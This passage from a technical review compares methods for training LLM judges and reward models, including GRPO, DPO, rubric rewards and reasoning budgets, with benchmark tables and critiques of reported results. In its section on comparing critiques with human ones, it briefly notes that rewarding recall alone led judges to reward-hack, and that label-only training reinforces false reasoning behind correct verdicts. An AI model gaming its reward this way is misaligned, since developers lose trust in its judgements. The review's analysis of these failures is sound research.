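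How much reasoning helps a judge depends on what it has to check. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, where the judge can verify intermediate steps. It helped little on safety and knowledge questions and sometimes lowered accuracy, for example when the judge introduced irrelevant considerations.

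Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek found a similar pattern when they tested DeepSeek-R1, a model known for long reasoning, as a judge on 300 RewardBench items. It was right on 95.6% of the Reasoning items but only 73.3% of the Safety items. With greedy decoding, DeepSeek-GRM scored 83.8% on the full Reasoning subset and 88.0% on the full Safety subset.

More reasoning also brings diminishing returns in some models. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs at its default setting and again at a higher one. The higher setting raised its reasoning from about 2,400 to 10,400 tokens per proof and the total cost from $7.07 to $28.61. Ten pass-or-fail decisions changed, but agreement with the reference grades stayed at 84.0%. Raising GPT-OSS-120B from minimal to maximum effort, however, increased its agreement from 72% to 84%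 on another sample.

A video judge in *PlaylistEval* (2026) gained 7.8 percentage points when its reasoning setting went from minimal to medium. Going from low to high added only 0.5 points, although the judge wrote nearly twice as much. Developers therefore have to measure the effect for their own model, and a moderate setting is a sensible place to start.

How a system organises the extra computation can matter more than the amount of reasoning. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested whether judges notice facts missing from clinical notes. On 151 pairs of notes, a high reasoning budget raised a single-prompt judge's score from 0.570 to 0.670. A two-stage system that listed the facts and then checked each one separately scored 0.786. With both a list of facts and a high reasoning budget, the single-prompt judge scored 0.699, so checking each fact separately seems to have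 helped beyond providing the list. This supports judging one criterion at a time, as Dual RM does, although this system combined the checks instead of selecting one.

There is less evidence on whether a fixed token budget is better used for one long chain of reasoning or several short ones. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tested models on mathematics problems with a budget of 16,000 tokens. Dividing the tokens among parallel attempts gave around 22% higher accuracy than repeatedly prompting the model to continue a single attempt. The advantage may be smaller for judges that compare two responses, because their wrong verdicts on a pair are all the same, whereas wrong answers to a mathematics problem can differ from each other.

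In the Gemini test, grading every proof four times at the default setting would have cost $28.28, almost the same as grading each proof once at the higher setting. If a vote over the four gradings agreed with the reference grades more than 84.0% of the time, sampling would be the better use of the money for that judge.

Developers can also have the judge reason only about pairs that need it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained a router, RACER, that decides for each pair whether the judge should reason. It maximises the expected share of correct verdicts while keeping average token use below a set limit. A router trained mostly on chat queries could exceed the limit if users start sending more code. RACER guards against this by optimising for the least favourable mix of queries within a set distance of its training data.

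The survey of reward models by Liu and colleagues suggests lightweight or cascaded checks for systems that handle many requests. In a cascade, a scorer could choose the better response in pairs with a large score difference and pass close pairs to a judge. This saves the most computation when the scorer is accurate on easy pairs, but it relies on the score difference as a measure of confidence. An overconfident scorer would pass too few pairs to the judge and get some wrong that the judge would have got right.

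## Training the judge with preference labels, DPO and GRPO

Sampling and selection can only use judgements the judge can write, so developers also train the judge. The simplest training signal is the preference label. The judge compares the answers to a query and receives a reward if its verdict matches the annotators' choice. This makes verdicts more accurate but can make critiques worse, so several newer methods reward the critique as well.

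### Training on verdicts alone

Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-GRM in two stages. In the first, a pretrained model judged each item several times. They discarded judgements with the wrong verdict and dropped any item the model judged correctly every time, because it was too easy. They then trained the model to imitate the remaining judgements, which they mixed with general instruction data.

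For items on which the model never reached the right verdict, the developers could name the best answer in the prompt as a hint. Critiques written with this hint sometimes contained shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks.

The second stage uses GRPO. The judge writes several judgements of the same item, each judgement i earns a reward r, and its advantage is

A(i) = (r(i) − mean(r)) / std(r),

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. Every word in a judgement shares this advantage. If ρ is a word's current probability divided by its probability when the judge wrote it, GRPO maximises the average over all words of

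min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A).

The clip function keeps ρ within the stated limits. With ε at 0.2, raising the probability of a word in a good judgement by more than 20% adds nothing more to the objective, which keeps each update small. Developers often subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the judge drifts away from the starting model.

DeepSeek-GRM earns +1 if it gives the best answer a strictly higher score than all the others, and −1 otherwise. If the first of three answers is the best, scores of 8, 7 and 7 earn +1, while 8, 8 and 3 earn −1. Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages. Liu and colleagues gave no reward for correct formatting and relied on a stronger KL penalty to preserve the format.

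They measured what each part of the training contributed, using the average over four benchmarks:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| General instruction data only | 66.1 |
| General instruction data, then GRPO | 68.7 |
| First stage only | 68.8 |
| First stage, without hinted judgements | 68.0 |
| First stage, without unhinted judgements | 67.4 |
| First stage, without general instruction data | 63.3 |
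| Both stages | 69.9 |

GRPO added 2.6 points to a model that had never imitated filtered judgements, but only 1.1 to one that had completed the full first stage, so the gains from the two stages seem to overlap considerably. GRPO also made voting more effective. It raised the score with eight votes from 69.3 to 70.6, but the score for a single sampled judgement only from 67.8 to 67.9.

### How label-only training can harm critiques

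As the first section explained, a judge can easily pick the right answer for poor reasons, whereas a faulty derivation in mathematics seldom ends in the right answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. On pairs from HelpSteer3, however, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, a rate between those given earlier for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the 7-billion-parameter judge.

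Because GRPO gives every word in a judgement the same advantage, it reinforces false statements that accompany a correct verdict. On the savings query, suppose a judge prefers answer A and says it wins on three criteria, asking for missing information, showing the calculation and being concise, although only B shows a calculation. If the label favours A, this judgement still earns the full reward, and the judge learns to score each criterion in favour of the answer it chooses.

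*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* found this effect in a judge based on Qwen3-4B. Training on preference labels alone raised the accuracy of its final verdicts on HelpSteer3 from 72.75% to 74.93%. Over the same training, its criteria became less similar to human ones and its verdicts on individual criteria became less accurate, which final-verdict accuracy alone would not have shown.

### Checking each criterion separately

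The same study introduces STEP-GRM, a judge that writes a list of criteria, a verdict on each one (A, B or a tie), and a final verdict. Two additional training signals supervise the steps before the final verdict.

One signal comes from a probe, a small model that takes the query, both answers and a single criterion, and picks the answer that better meets the criterion. The probe is not given the judge's final choice. The judge's reward includes the share of its criterion verdicts that agree with the probe's. In the savings example, the probe should pick B for "shows the calculation", so the judge would get 2/3 instead of 1 for its criterion verdicts.

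The other signal guides the choice of criteria. During training, the judge recalculates the probability of each word it wrote, this time with a reference rubric in its prompt. Training favours the words that the rubric makes more probable. If Δ is the change in a word's log-probability, the word gets the weight

g = 1 / (1 + exp(−5Δ)).

A word that becomes twice as probable gets a weight of 0.97, and one that becomes half as probable gets 0.03. After training, the judge doesn't need the probe or the reference rubric.

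| Training | Final verdicts right (%) | Agreement with human criteria (%) | Criterion verdicts right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 72.75 | 30.18 | 58.62 |
| GRPO on labels only | 74.93 | 27.43 | 54.28 |
| STEP-GRM without rubric guidance | 76.15 | 28.76 | 63.37 |
| STEP-GRM without the probe | 75.56 | 32.47 | 56.45 |
| STEP-GRM | 76.68 | 35.25 | 65.75 |

The last column covers only criteria that match a human one. Each signal mainly improves the step it supervises, and the complete method does best on all three measures. Accuracy gains on other benchmarks were smaller. The 4-billion-parameter STEP-GRM scored 85.3% on RewardBench and 74.0% on RM-Bench, compared with 83.5% and 73.2% for label-only GRPO.

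The quality of the probe mattered more than its size. With an untrained Qwen3-4B as the probe, the judge scored 83.7% on RewardBench, close to the label-only result. An untrained Qwen3-32B raised the score only to 84.3%. The trained probe had 4 billion parameters and learned from 10,000 comparisons annotated by a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B.

That larger model also supplied annotations for the supervised stage, and Qwen3.5-Plus, from the same family, calculated the two process measures in the table. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect tendencies these models share. The comparison with human feedback reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because Qwen3.5-Plus also turned that feedback into reference evaluations.

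### Comparing critiques with human ones

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses human critiques directly. Its method, RM-NLHF, gives the judge a reward of −1 for an invalid format, 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a right verdict with a poor critique, and 1 + λ for a right verdict with a good critique, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

To check whether a critique is good, GPT-5-mini extracts its main points and compares them with those in the human critique. Suppose the human made two main points and the judge made three, one of which matches. The precision is 1/3 and the recall is 1/2. Their harmonic mean (F1) is 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the judge gets no bonus. With two matching points, F1 would be 0.8 and the judge would get the bonus. A judge can raise its recall just by making more points, and the researchers found that rewarding recall alone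 tended to cause reward hacking.

Giving the bonus only on pairs that had a human critique worked worse than giving no bonus, which the researchers attribute to conflicting rewards. They therefore used MetaRM, described earlier, to supply the bonus for the remaining data. They kept updating it during training because a fixed version became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed.

The bonus helps less than the paper reports. It reports that the 7-billion-parameter judge averages 64.8% over seven benchmarks with the bonus and 61.6% without it, a gain of 3.2 points. But the seven scores listed for the full method average 63.4%, which makes the gain 1.9 points. The method lengthened each training step by 26%, from 156 to 196 seconds, with GPT-5-mini grading some critiques while the judge wrote others.

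A later comparison found almost no gain in accuracy. *EnGRICH* retrained RM-NLHF and several other methods on the same 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of which had human critiques. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks, which overlap only partly with those in the original study.

| Training | Qwen3-4B (%) | Gemma3-12B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.91 | 63.10 |
| Supervised on human critiques | 61.41 | 65.20 |
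| DPO | 65.83 | 66.86 |
| GRPO on labels only | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |

RM-NLHF scored 0.3 points higher than label-only GRPO with one base model and 0.2 points lower with the other. The original RM-NLHF study used 164,000 pairs, so the smaller dataset in this comparison may have put the method at a disadvantage. The comparison also comes from a paper proposing a competing method, so an independent test of both methods would be useful.

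EnGRICH turns human critiques into lists of key points instead of a single similarity grade. One model writes the points that a sound critique of the two answers should cover. A verifier then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. With m, u and e as the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points, the critique's grade is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique that matches three of five points and omits the other two scores 6/8, or 0.75. If it gets those two points wrong instead, it scores 6/10, or 0.60, so an error lowers the score more than an omission does. As in RM-NLHF, the score counts only when the verdict is right.

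The list of points also helps when every judgement in a group is wrong, which makes all the rewards zero and leaves GRPO with nothing to compare. EnGRICH then picks one failed judgement and prompts the judge for a new one, showing it the key points and the verifier's marks but not the right verdict. If the new verdict is right, the new judgement replaces the failed one and gives the group a positive example.

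The model that writes the key points also needs continued training. Several of its lists are used to grade the same set of critiques, and a list gets a higher reward if it ranks critiques with correct verdicts above those with incorrect ones. Where a human critique exists, the list's ranking should also match the one derived from that critique. Freezing this model after its initial training on human critiques lowered the Gemma judge's average to 66.7%, below the 67.4% from training on labels alone, so the 12,000 human critiques are not enough on their own.

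Removing the grade q from the reward lowered the average to 68.2% and raised the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques from 17.1% to 25.8%. GPT-5.5 judged whether critiques were reliable by comparing them with human ones.

### Training the rubric writer and the judge in turns

When separate models write and apply the rubric, developers have to decide which one to train. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained both. Their system, Rubric-ARM, starts with supervised training like that of OpenRubrics and then alternates between two steps:

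1. The rubric writer stays fixed and writes one rubric per query, which the system stores. GRPO trains the judge to reach the right verdict with these rubrics and to address every criterion.
2. The judge stays fixed. GRPO trains the rubric writer, and a rubric earns 1 if the judge reaches the right verdict with it and 0 otherwise.

Changing both models at once would make their rewards hard to interpret. If a rubric failed, the cause could be the rubric or a judge that had just changed. Xu and colleagues train the judge first because they expect the rubric writer's updates to be noisier. Let p(R) be the probability that the judge is right with rubric R, and let u be the gradient of the log-probability of the output being trained. For the judge with a stored rubric, the variance of the update is

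p(R) · (1 − p(R)) · |u|².

The rubric writer's updates have a corresponding term, averaged over rubrics, and a second term, the variance of p(R) · u from rubric to rubric, which comes from trying different rubrics, some of which work better than others. The proof that the rubric writer's total variance is larger also needs an assumption about the relative size of the two models' gradients. Xu and colleagues argue the assumption is mild, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

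GRPO handles useless rubrics better than the label filter described earlier. It compares several rubrics for the same pair, so a rubric that leads to the right verdict 90% of the time will, on average, have a higher advantage than a vague one that leaves the judge's accuracy at 70%. But as with the filter, the reward depends only on the verdict, so a rubric that leads to the right verdict by accident still earns the full reward.

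Xu and colleagues report an average gain of 4.7% for Rubric-ARM on reward model benchmarks. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, however, reports that Rubric-ARM scored lower than Rubric-RM, the earlier OpenRubrics judge with the same base model, on both RewardBench (78.3% against 82.7%) and RM-Bench (66.2% against 70.0%). Within RewardBench, Rubric-ARM was better on Chat Hard (81.0% against 76.2%) and Reasoning (82.2% against 78.4%) but worse on Safety (59.3% against 83.9%). Whether it scores higher overall therefore depends on how much of a benchmark concerns safety.

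### DPO on pairs of judgements

The methods above all generate new judgements during training. DPO instead uses a fixed set of pairs, each with a chosen judgement c and a rejected judgement d of the same two answers. For any judgement o, let

m(o) = log(π(o) / π₀(o)),

where π is the probability that the judge in training gives to o, and π₀ is the probability it gave before DPO. The loss for a pair is

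−log(1 / (1 + exp(−b · (m(c) − m(d))))).

The constant b controls how strongly the loss responds to these changes in probability. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss from the first section, with b · m in place of the scorer's number. At the start of training, m is zero for both judgements and the loss is 0.69. If b is 0.1, doubling the probability of the chosen judgement and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.63.

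With labels alone, developers can pair a right verdict with a wrong one, as Mahan and colleagues did. For Dual RM, Liang and colleagues pair two judgements if their meta-rewards differ by more than 20. They compare judgements based on different criteria to improve planning, and judgements that share the same list of criteria and selected criterion to improve judging.

The published rule doesn't use the preference label. It can therefore rank two judgements with the same verdict, which a label can't do. In the scoring example with criteria A, B and C, suppose people preferred answer 1. Criteria A and B then both lead to the right verdict, but their meta-rewards are 2.2 and −0.8. With a low enough threshold, DPO would train the model to prefer A. The rule can also rank a wrong verdict above a right one if the scorer makes a mistake.

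With a threshold of 20, that example would yield no training pairs, because its largest gap is 3.0. A pair would qualify if, for instance, one judgement's revision raised the weaker answer's score by 12 and the other judgement received a penalty of 9. The scorer's numbers must therefore often be many points apart.

The threshold therefore suits only the scorer it was set for. If another scorer ranked every answer identically but gave scores one third as large, the equivalent threshold would be about 6.7, and leaving it at 20 would discard most of the data. The threshold also favours kinds of query where the scorer's scores vary widely, even if the judge needs more practice on others. Keeping a fixed share of the examples for each kind of query, chosen by widest score gap, would avoid both problems.

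A very large gap may also arise because the model broke off halfway through a revision. The score could then drop sharply, and DPO would reject a judgement that had nothing wrong with it. Developers should read a sample of the pairs with the widest gaps before training on them. Once a pair passes the threshold, the size of its gap doesn't affect the DPO loss, so a gap of 21 counts the same as a gap of 60.

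### Dual RM's reward for GRPO

For GRPO, Liang and colleagues combine the meta-reward with the label. All the judgements in a group work from the same fixed list of criteria, and the judge has to select one and apply it. The system first rescales the meta-rewards s within the group to run from 0 to 1:

n(i) = (s(i) − min(s)) / (max(s) − min(s)).

The reward is then

r(i) = β · (n(i) + 1) if the verdict is right, and
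r(i) = β · n(i) if it is wrong.

By default, β is the mean of the right-or-wrong rewards, taken here as the group's share of right verdicts. If the scoring example had a fourth criterion, D, with a right verdict and a meta-reward of 1.0, three of the four verdicts would be right and β would be 0.75.

| Criterion | Meta-reward | Verdict | Rescaled | Reward | Advantage | Advantage from labels only |
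|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | Right | 1.0 | 1.50 | 1.18 | 0.58 |
| D | 1.0 | Right | 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| C | −0.2 | Wrong | 0.2 | 0.15 | −1.47 | −1.73 |
| B | −0.8 | Right | 0.0 | 0.75 | −0.29 | 0.58 |

A reward based on labels alone scores A, B and D equally. The changed reward favors A about twice as strongly as D and discourages B, although B's verdict was right. B ranks last only because of the penalty in the Consistency formula, so the problems with that penalty described earlier carry over into training.

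A wrong verdict's reward can equal that of a right verdict in the same group but never exceed it. The wrong verdict with the highest meta-reward receives β · 1, and the right verdict with the lowest receives β · (0 + 1). If C had had the highest meta-reward in the group, it would have tied with B at 0.75. RM-NLHF and EnGRICH prevent these ties by giving no credit for the critique when the verdict is wrong.

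Any positive β gives the same advantages, because β multiplies every reward in the group and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Replacing 0.75 with 0.1 or 10 would leave the advantages in the table unchanged. When every verdict in a group is wrong, β is 0, so all rewards are 0 and the judge learns nothing from that group. With a fixed positive β, GRPO would instead reinforce the wrong verdict with the best meta-reward.

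A group in which every verdict is right gives no signal under label-only rewards, because all the rewards are equal. Such groups are common with accurate judges. If a judge is right 84% of the time on every pair, four independent verdicts will all be right in about half the groups. Dual RM can still learn from these groups by ranking the judgements on their meta-rewards. STEP-GRM avoided the problem by training only on harder pairs, which the supervised judge got right in two to six of eight attempts, and 5,000 such pairs were enough for its GRPO stage.

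Learning from groups where every verdict is right can amplify noise, because dividing by the group's standard deviation makes small differences in meta-reward count as much as large ones. Four right verdicts with meta-rewards of 2.200, 2.201, 2.202 and 2.203 have advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, exactly the same as if the meta-rewards were 0, 10, 20 and 30. If the judgements are about equally good, the judge is learning from noise in the scorer or in the wording of the revisions. EnGRICH subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so small differences in reward remain small differences in advantage.

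### What Dual RM's training achieved

Liang and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that can read images as well as text, and used the Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K-v0.2 dataset. Qwen3-32B wrote the first set of judgements. In the supervised stage, the judge learned to imitate the judgements with the highest meta-rewards, and this training also corrected its formatting errors. The scorer, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, didn't change during training.

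For GRPO, the judge generated four judgements per pair. Scoring them required eight revised answers, so each pair took 12 generations. Liang and colleagues used no KL penalty, unlike DeepSeek-GRM's developers. The table gives accuracy with a single criterion and no test-time selection, along with the approximate training time on eight A800 GPUs.

| Training | RewardBench (%) | Chat Hard part (%) | RM-Bench (%) | Safety part (%) | Hours |
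|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2 | 66.8 | 65.7 | 84.3 | – |
| Supervised | 83.6 | 66.2 | 67.5 | 84.5 | 2 |
| DPO | 86.1 | 73.5 | 70.6 | 84.6 | 10 |
| GRPO | 88.4 | 82.0 | 72.9 | 93.0 | 30 |

GRPO beat DPO by 2.3 points on both RewardBench and RM-Bench. Nearly all of the difference came from Chat Hard on RewardBench and Safety on RM-Bench. None of the training helped on RM-Bench's coding questions, where accuracy stayed between 57.4% and 57.7%. Liang and colleagues attribute the weaker RM-Bench results to training on a single dataset.

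Part of the gain on Chat Hard may come from the judge favoring shorter answers after training. Liang and colleagues note that the better answers tend to be shorter in Chat Hard and longer in Chat and Reasoning. Accuracy on Chat fell from 94.3% before training to 92.2% after GRPO. But accuracy on Reasoning rose from 84.1% to 91.1% with GRPO and 92.2% with DPO, so length can't explain all the results.

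The paper highlights that the GRPO judge outperformed earlier judges trained with GRPO, including J1-Llama-8B and RM-R1. It beat both on RewardBench, where J1-Llama-8B scored 85.7% and the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 scored 85.2%, but J1-Llama-8B was slightly ahead on RM-Bench, with 73.4%. R3-Qwen3-8B, also in the comparison, beat the GRPO judge on both benchmarks, with 88.8% on RewardBench and 81.4% on RM-Bench. These judges differ in base model and training data, so the comparison is weak evidence of which training method is best.

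Dual RM lacks a comparison with GRPO that starts from the same model and data but uses only right-or-wrong rewards. In the EnGRICH comparison, label-only GRPO raised untrained judges' average scores by 3.0 and 4.3 points on other benchmarks. Labels alone could account for much of Dual RM's 6.2-point gain on RewardBench, so we can't tell how much the meta-reward added.

### Choosing between DPO and GRPO

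Dual RM's results seem to favour GRPO, but its GRPO version also trained for three times as long as the DPO version and used preference labels in its reward, whereas the published DPO rule does not use these labels. In the EnGRICH comparison, which gave both methods the same data and base models, GRPO was ahead by only 0.1 points with Qwen3-4B and 0.6 with Gemma3-12B. With both base models, GRPO did better than DPO on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench but worse on LitBench, a creative writing benchmark.

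DPO is more practical when each judgement is expensive to score. Developers can write and score all the revisions in advance, inspect the pairs, and reuse them for several training runs. They can also include judgements by a stronger model. DPO also suits a first attempt, because a mistake in the scoring formula is easier to find in a fixed dataset than in a 30-hour training run.

GRPO makes more sense than DPO when scoring takes little compute, as it does when the reward only compares a verdict with a label, and when the judge's mistakes change during training. A fixed set of pairs can't include mistakes the judge starts to make later. GRPO needs items on which the judge is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, or a reward that can rank judgements with the same verdict. Developers should also check a sample of critiques regularly, because verdict accuracy can keep rising while the reasons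 in the critiques get worse.

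## Training the assistant with rubric rewards

Once a judge is ready, developers can use its ratings to train the assistant, the model that answers users. The judge usually stays fixed during this training. Developers first have to combine the judge's ratings on several criteria into one reward, and then choose whether to train with DPO or GRPO.

### Combining criterion scores

The weighted sum from the first section tends to grow with the number of criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, divide it by the total weight:

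r(x, y) = (w1 · c1 + … + wk · ck) / (w1 + … + wk).

Here c is 1 if the answer y to the query x meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward lies between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is. With a single criterion, such as "the result equals the known solution", the formula reduces to the pass-or-fail checks that developers use in mathematics.

Gunjal and colleagues sort criteria into four categories and set each category's weight by hand. Criteria in the pitfall category describe common or risky mistakes and are worded so that an answer earns credit for avoiding them. The table applies their weights to an invented rubric for the savings query. Answer A asks for the interest rate, and answer B guesses a rate of 3% and uses it to calculate a figure. A new answer, C, asks for both missing details but also calculates a figure from a guessed rate.

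| Criterion | Category | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the interest rate | Essential | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Asks whether there will be one deposit or several | Important | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the formula | Optional | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids a figure based on a guessed rate | Pitfall | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | | | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.69 |

C wins narrowly, although it makes the mistake the pitfall is meant to prevent. Raising the pitfall's weight from 0.9 to 1.1 would put A ahead, and a developer can't tell from the query which weight is right.

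The alternative is to show the judge the whole rubric, including the categories, and ask for one score from 1 to 10. The judge can then give an otherwise good answer a low score because of a guessed figure. But nobody can see how much each criterion counted.

### How the two rewards compare

Gunjal and colleagues used both rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science queries. For each query, language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria based on a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini judged the assistant's answers.

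Training on the single overall score worked best. It beat training on a judge's 1-to-10 rating without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a 7% improvement on a score of 35% would be about 2.5 points. The GPQA-Diamond result is more independent of the training method, because HealthBench also grades answers by rubrics and GPT-4o-mini was again the judge.

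Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as easier to interpret but potentially brittle. The weights may not fully explain how the weighted sum compared with the overall score, because the judging also differed. The judge answered yes or no for each criterion to produce the weighted sum, but rated the answer as a whole on a finer scale to produce the overall score. A third version used the same generic criteria for every query and did worse, which Gunjal and colleagues attribute to requirements that a generic list misses.

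A smaller experiment helps separate the benefit of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The assistant trained on 3,500 HealthBench queries and was tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge had when scoring | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Query and answer only | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9 |
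| A human-written rubric | 34.8 |

A reference answer alone added 7.8 points and a rubric alone added 8.1. A rubric made from the reference answer added 12.0, so the benefits only partly overlap. The paper says even its weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" scoring against a reference, but the difference in the table is only 0.3 points. Developers with good reference answers but no rubrics could get much of the improvement by showing the references to the judge.

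### Two routes from the judge to the assistant

DPO needs pairs of answers with a label. Xu and colleagues produce them with Rubric-ARM, the rubric writer and judge that they trained jointly, as follows:

1. The assistant writes two answers to a query.
2. The rubric writer produces a rubric from the query alone.
3. The judge compares the answers by that rubric twice, with their order swapped the second time.
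4. The developers keep the pair if both verdicts agree.
5. DPO trains the assistant to favour the preferred answer in each remaining pair.

In iterative DPO, the improved assistant then writes new pairs and the process repeats, so the pairs reflect its current mistakes.

GRPO needs a number for each answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* the procedure runs like this:

1. The assistant writes 16 answers to a query.
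2. The judge scores each answer with the query's rubric.
3. GRPO compares each score with the group's average and reinforces the answers above it.
4. The updated assistant answers the next batch of queries.

With 7 to 20 criteria per query, the weighted sum requires 112 to 320 criterion checks for each group of 16 answers. The overall score requires only 16 ratings, which is a practical reason to prefer it.

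A pairwise judge can also supply rewards for GRPO. In Xu and colleagues' method, the assistant writes one reference answer by greedy decoding, then samples several others. The judge compares each sample with the reference in both orders. A sample earns 1 if it wins both comparisons, 0.5 if it wins one and 0 if it wins neither. A judge that always picked the first answer would give every sample 0.5, so this bias would not train the assistant to favor any of them.

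GRPO uses the relative sizes of the reward gaps between answers, while DPO uses only which answer in a pair scored higher. If answers A, B and C to the savings query formed a GRPO group, their advantages would be 0.64, −1.41 and 0.77, so the assistant would learn that A and C are both much better than B. In DPO, a pair in which C beats A by 0.03 gets the same label as one in which C beats B by 0.59.

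### How well the trained assistants perform

In OpenRubrics, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by DPO on preferences from their judge, Rubric-RM. Xu and colleagues did the same with Rubric-ARM. The table compares these assistants with versions trained on preferences from the Skywork scorer and from RLCF, an earlier method that grades answers against a checklist.

| Training | IFEval | InfoBench | Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval | WildBench |
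|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 78.1 | 41.0 | 48.7 |
| DPO, Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 47.9 | – |
| DPO, RLCF | 78.6 | 84.1 | 44.1 | 50.5 |
| DPO, Rubric-RM | 79.5 | 83.0 | 48.6 | 53.6 |
| DPO, Rubric-ARM | 80.4 | 83.7 | 51.7 | 53.7 |
| Iterative DPO, Rubric-RM | 79.4 | 83.3 | 51.3 | 54.0 |
| Iterative DPO, Rubric-ARM | 80.8 | 85.0 | 53.4 | 55.7 |

IFEval tests explicit instructions, such as a word limit, that a program can check. InfoBench breaks open-ended instructions into separate requirements. In Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval and WildBench, a language model grades answers to more general requests. The fourth column averages the Arena-Hard scores with and without a style correction and the AlpacaEval scores with and without a length correction.

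The gains on IFEval are modest, at two to three and a half points, but they are good evidence because they don't depend on a language model's judgment. Training with Skywork lowered the IFEval score but raised the others. So rubrics seem to help the assistant follow explicit instructions, which is also where they helped judges most.

On Arena-Hard, the ranking of the Skywork and Rubric-RM assistants depends on whether the benchmark corrects for style. The Skywork assistant scored higher without the correction, 55.1 to 52.9, but lower with it, 50.3 to 53.1, so some of its advantage came from presentation.

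Many of the baseline figures come from earlier papers, so small differences are unreliable. Liu and colleagues reran RLCF on InfoBench and got 81.5 instead of the published 84.1. RLCF scores higher than Rubric-RM on the published figure but lower on the rerun. Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO also trained for more rounds than ordinary DPO, so it should be compared mainly with the other iterative versions.

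A more accurate judge doesn't always produce a noticeably better assistant. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% as a judge, and Rubric-RM averaged 70.1%. After one round of DPO, the assistants trained with them differed by 3.1 points on the combined Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval score but by only 0.1 on WildBench.

Specialised subjects may be harder. Liu and colleagues also trained an assistant with a version of Rubric-RM for science and medicine. Its HealthBench score rose from 21.6% to 23.8%, compared with 22.5% after training with ArmoRM, a conventional scorer, and 22.7% with RM-R1, a judge that reasons at length.

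### Does DPO or GRPO work better?

Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried both methods with the same judges in *R3*. An R3 judge can compare two answers or rate a single one, usually with a whole number from 1 to 5, so it suits either method. The assistant was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and GPT-4.1-mini graded it on WildBench and MT-Bench, a set of conversations scored out of 10.

| Training | MT-Bench, 8B judge | WildBench, 8B judge | MT-Bench, 14B judge | WildBench, 14B judge | Hours |
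|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.13 | 21.67 | 6.20 | 23.45 | 4 |
| GRPO, 4 answers per query | 5.66 | 18.72 | 5.83 | 15.87 | 16 |
| GRPO, 8 answers | 5.82 | 21.19 | 5.78 | 19.32 | 35 |
| GRPO, 16 answers | 6.07 | 22.68 | 5.87 | 18.65 | 88 |

The hours are approximate and refer to four H100 GPUs. DPO beat GRPO in eleven of the twelve comparisons and took far less time. With the 8B judge, GRPO improved as the group grew, and at 16 answers it passed DPO on WildBench. With the 14B judge, the WildBench score fell when the group grew from 8 answers to 16.

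Anugraha and colleagues conclude that DPO is generally stronger and more stable than GRPO, and they attribute this to calibration. GRPO computes its advantages from the judge's scores, so errors in those scores distort training, while DPO only needs the judge to rank the two responses in each pair correctly.

This explanation is plausible, but it applies only to some kinds of error. Because GRPO standardises the scores within each group, the advantages stay the same if a judge scores every answer a point too high or doubles every gap between scores. Uneven or random errors do change the advantages. If four equally good answers score 4, 4, 4 and 5, the last one gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Developers could test the explanation by replacing each score with the answer's rank in its group, which should improve GRPO if uneven spacing is the problem.

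Two features of the experiment make DPO's lead less certain. The assistant's WildBench score before training is 15.70 in the DPO results and 12.66 in the GRPO results, so the two evaluations probably differed. From those starting points, GRPO with the 8B judge and 16 answers gained 10.0 points and DPO gained 6.0. DPO also used pairs from an existing preference dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, while GRPO used answers that the 3-billion-parameter assistant generated, so DPO may have had better examples to learn from.

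Rubric-ARM's results point the other way. Xu and colleagues report DPO and GRPO in separate tables, but both used the same judge and the same starting assistant:

| Training with Rubric-ARM | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 80.4 | – | 47.1 | 42.5 |
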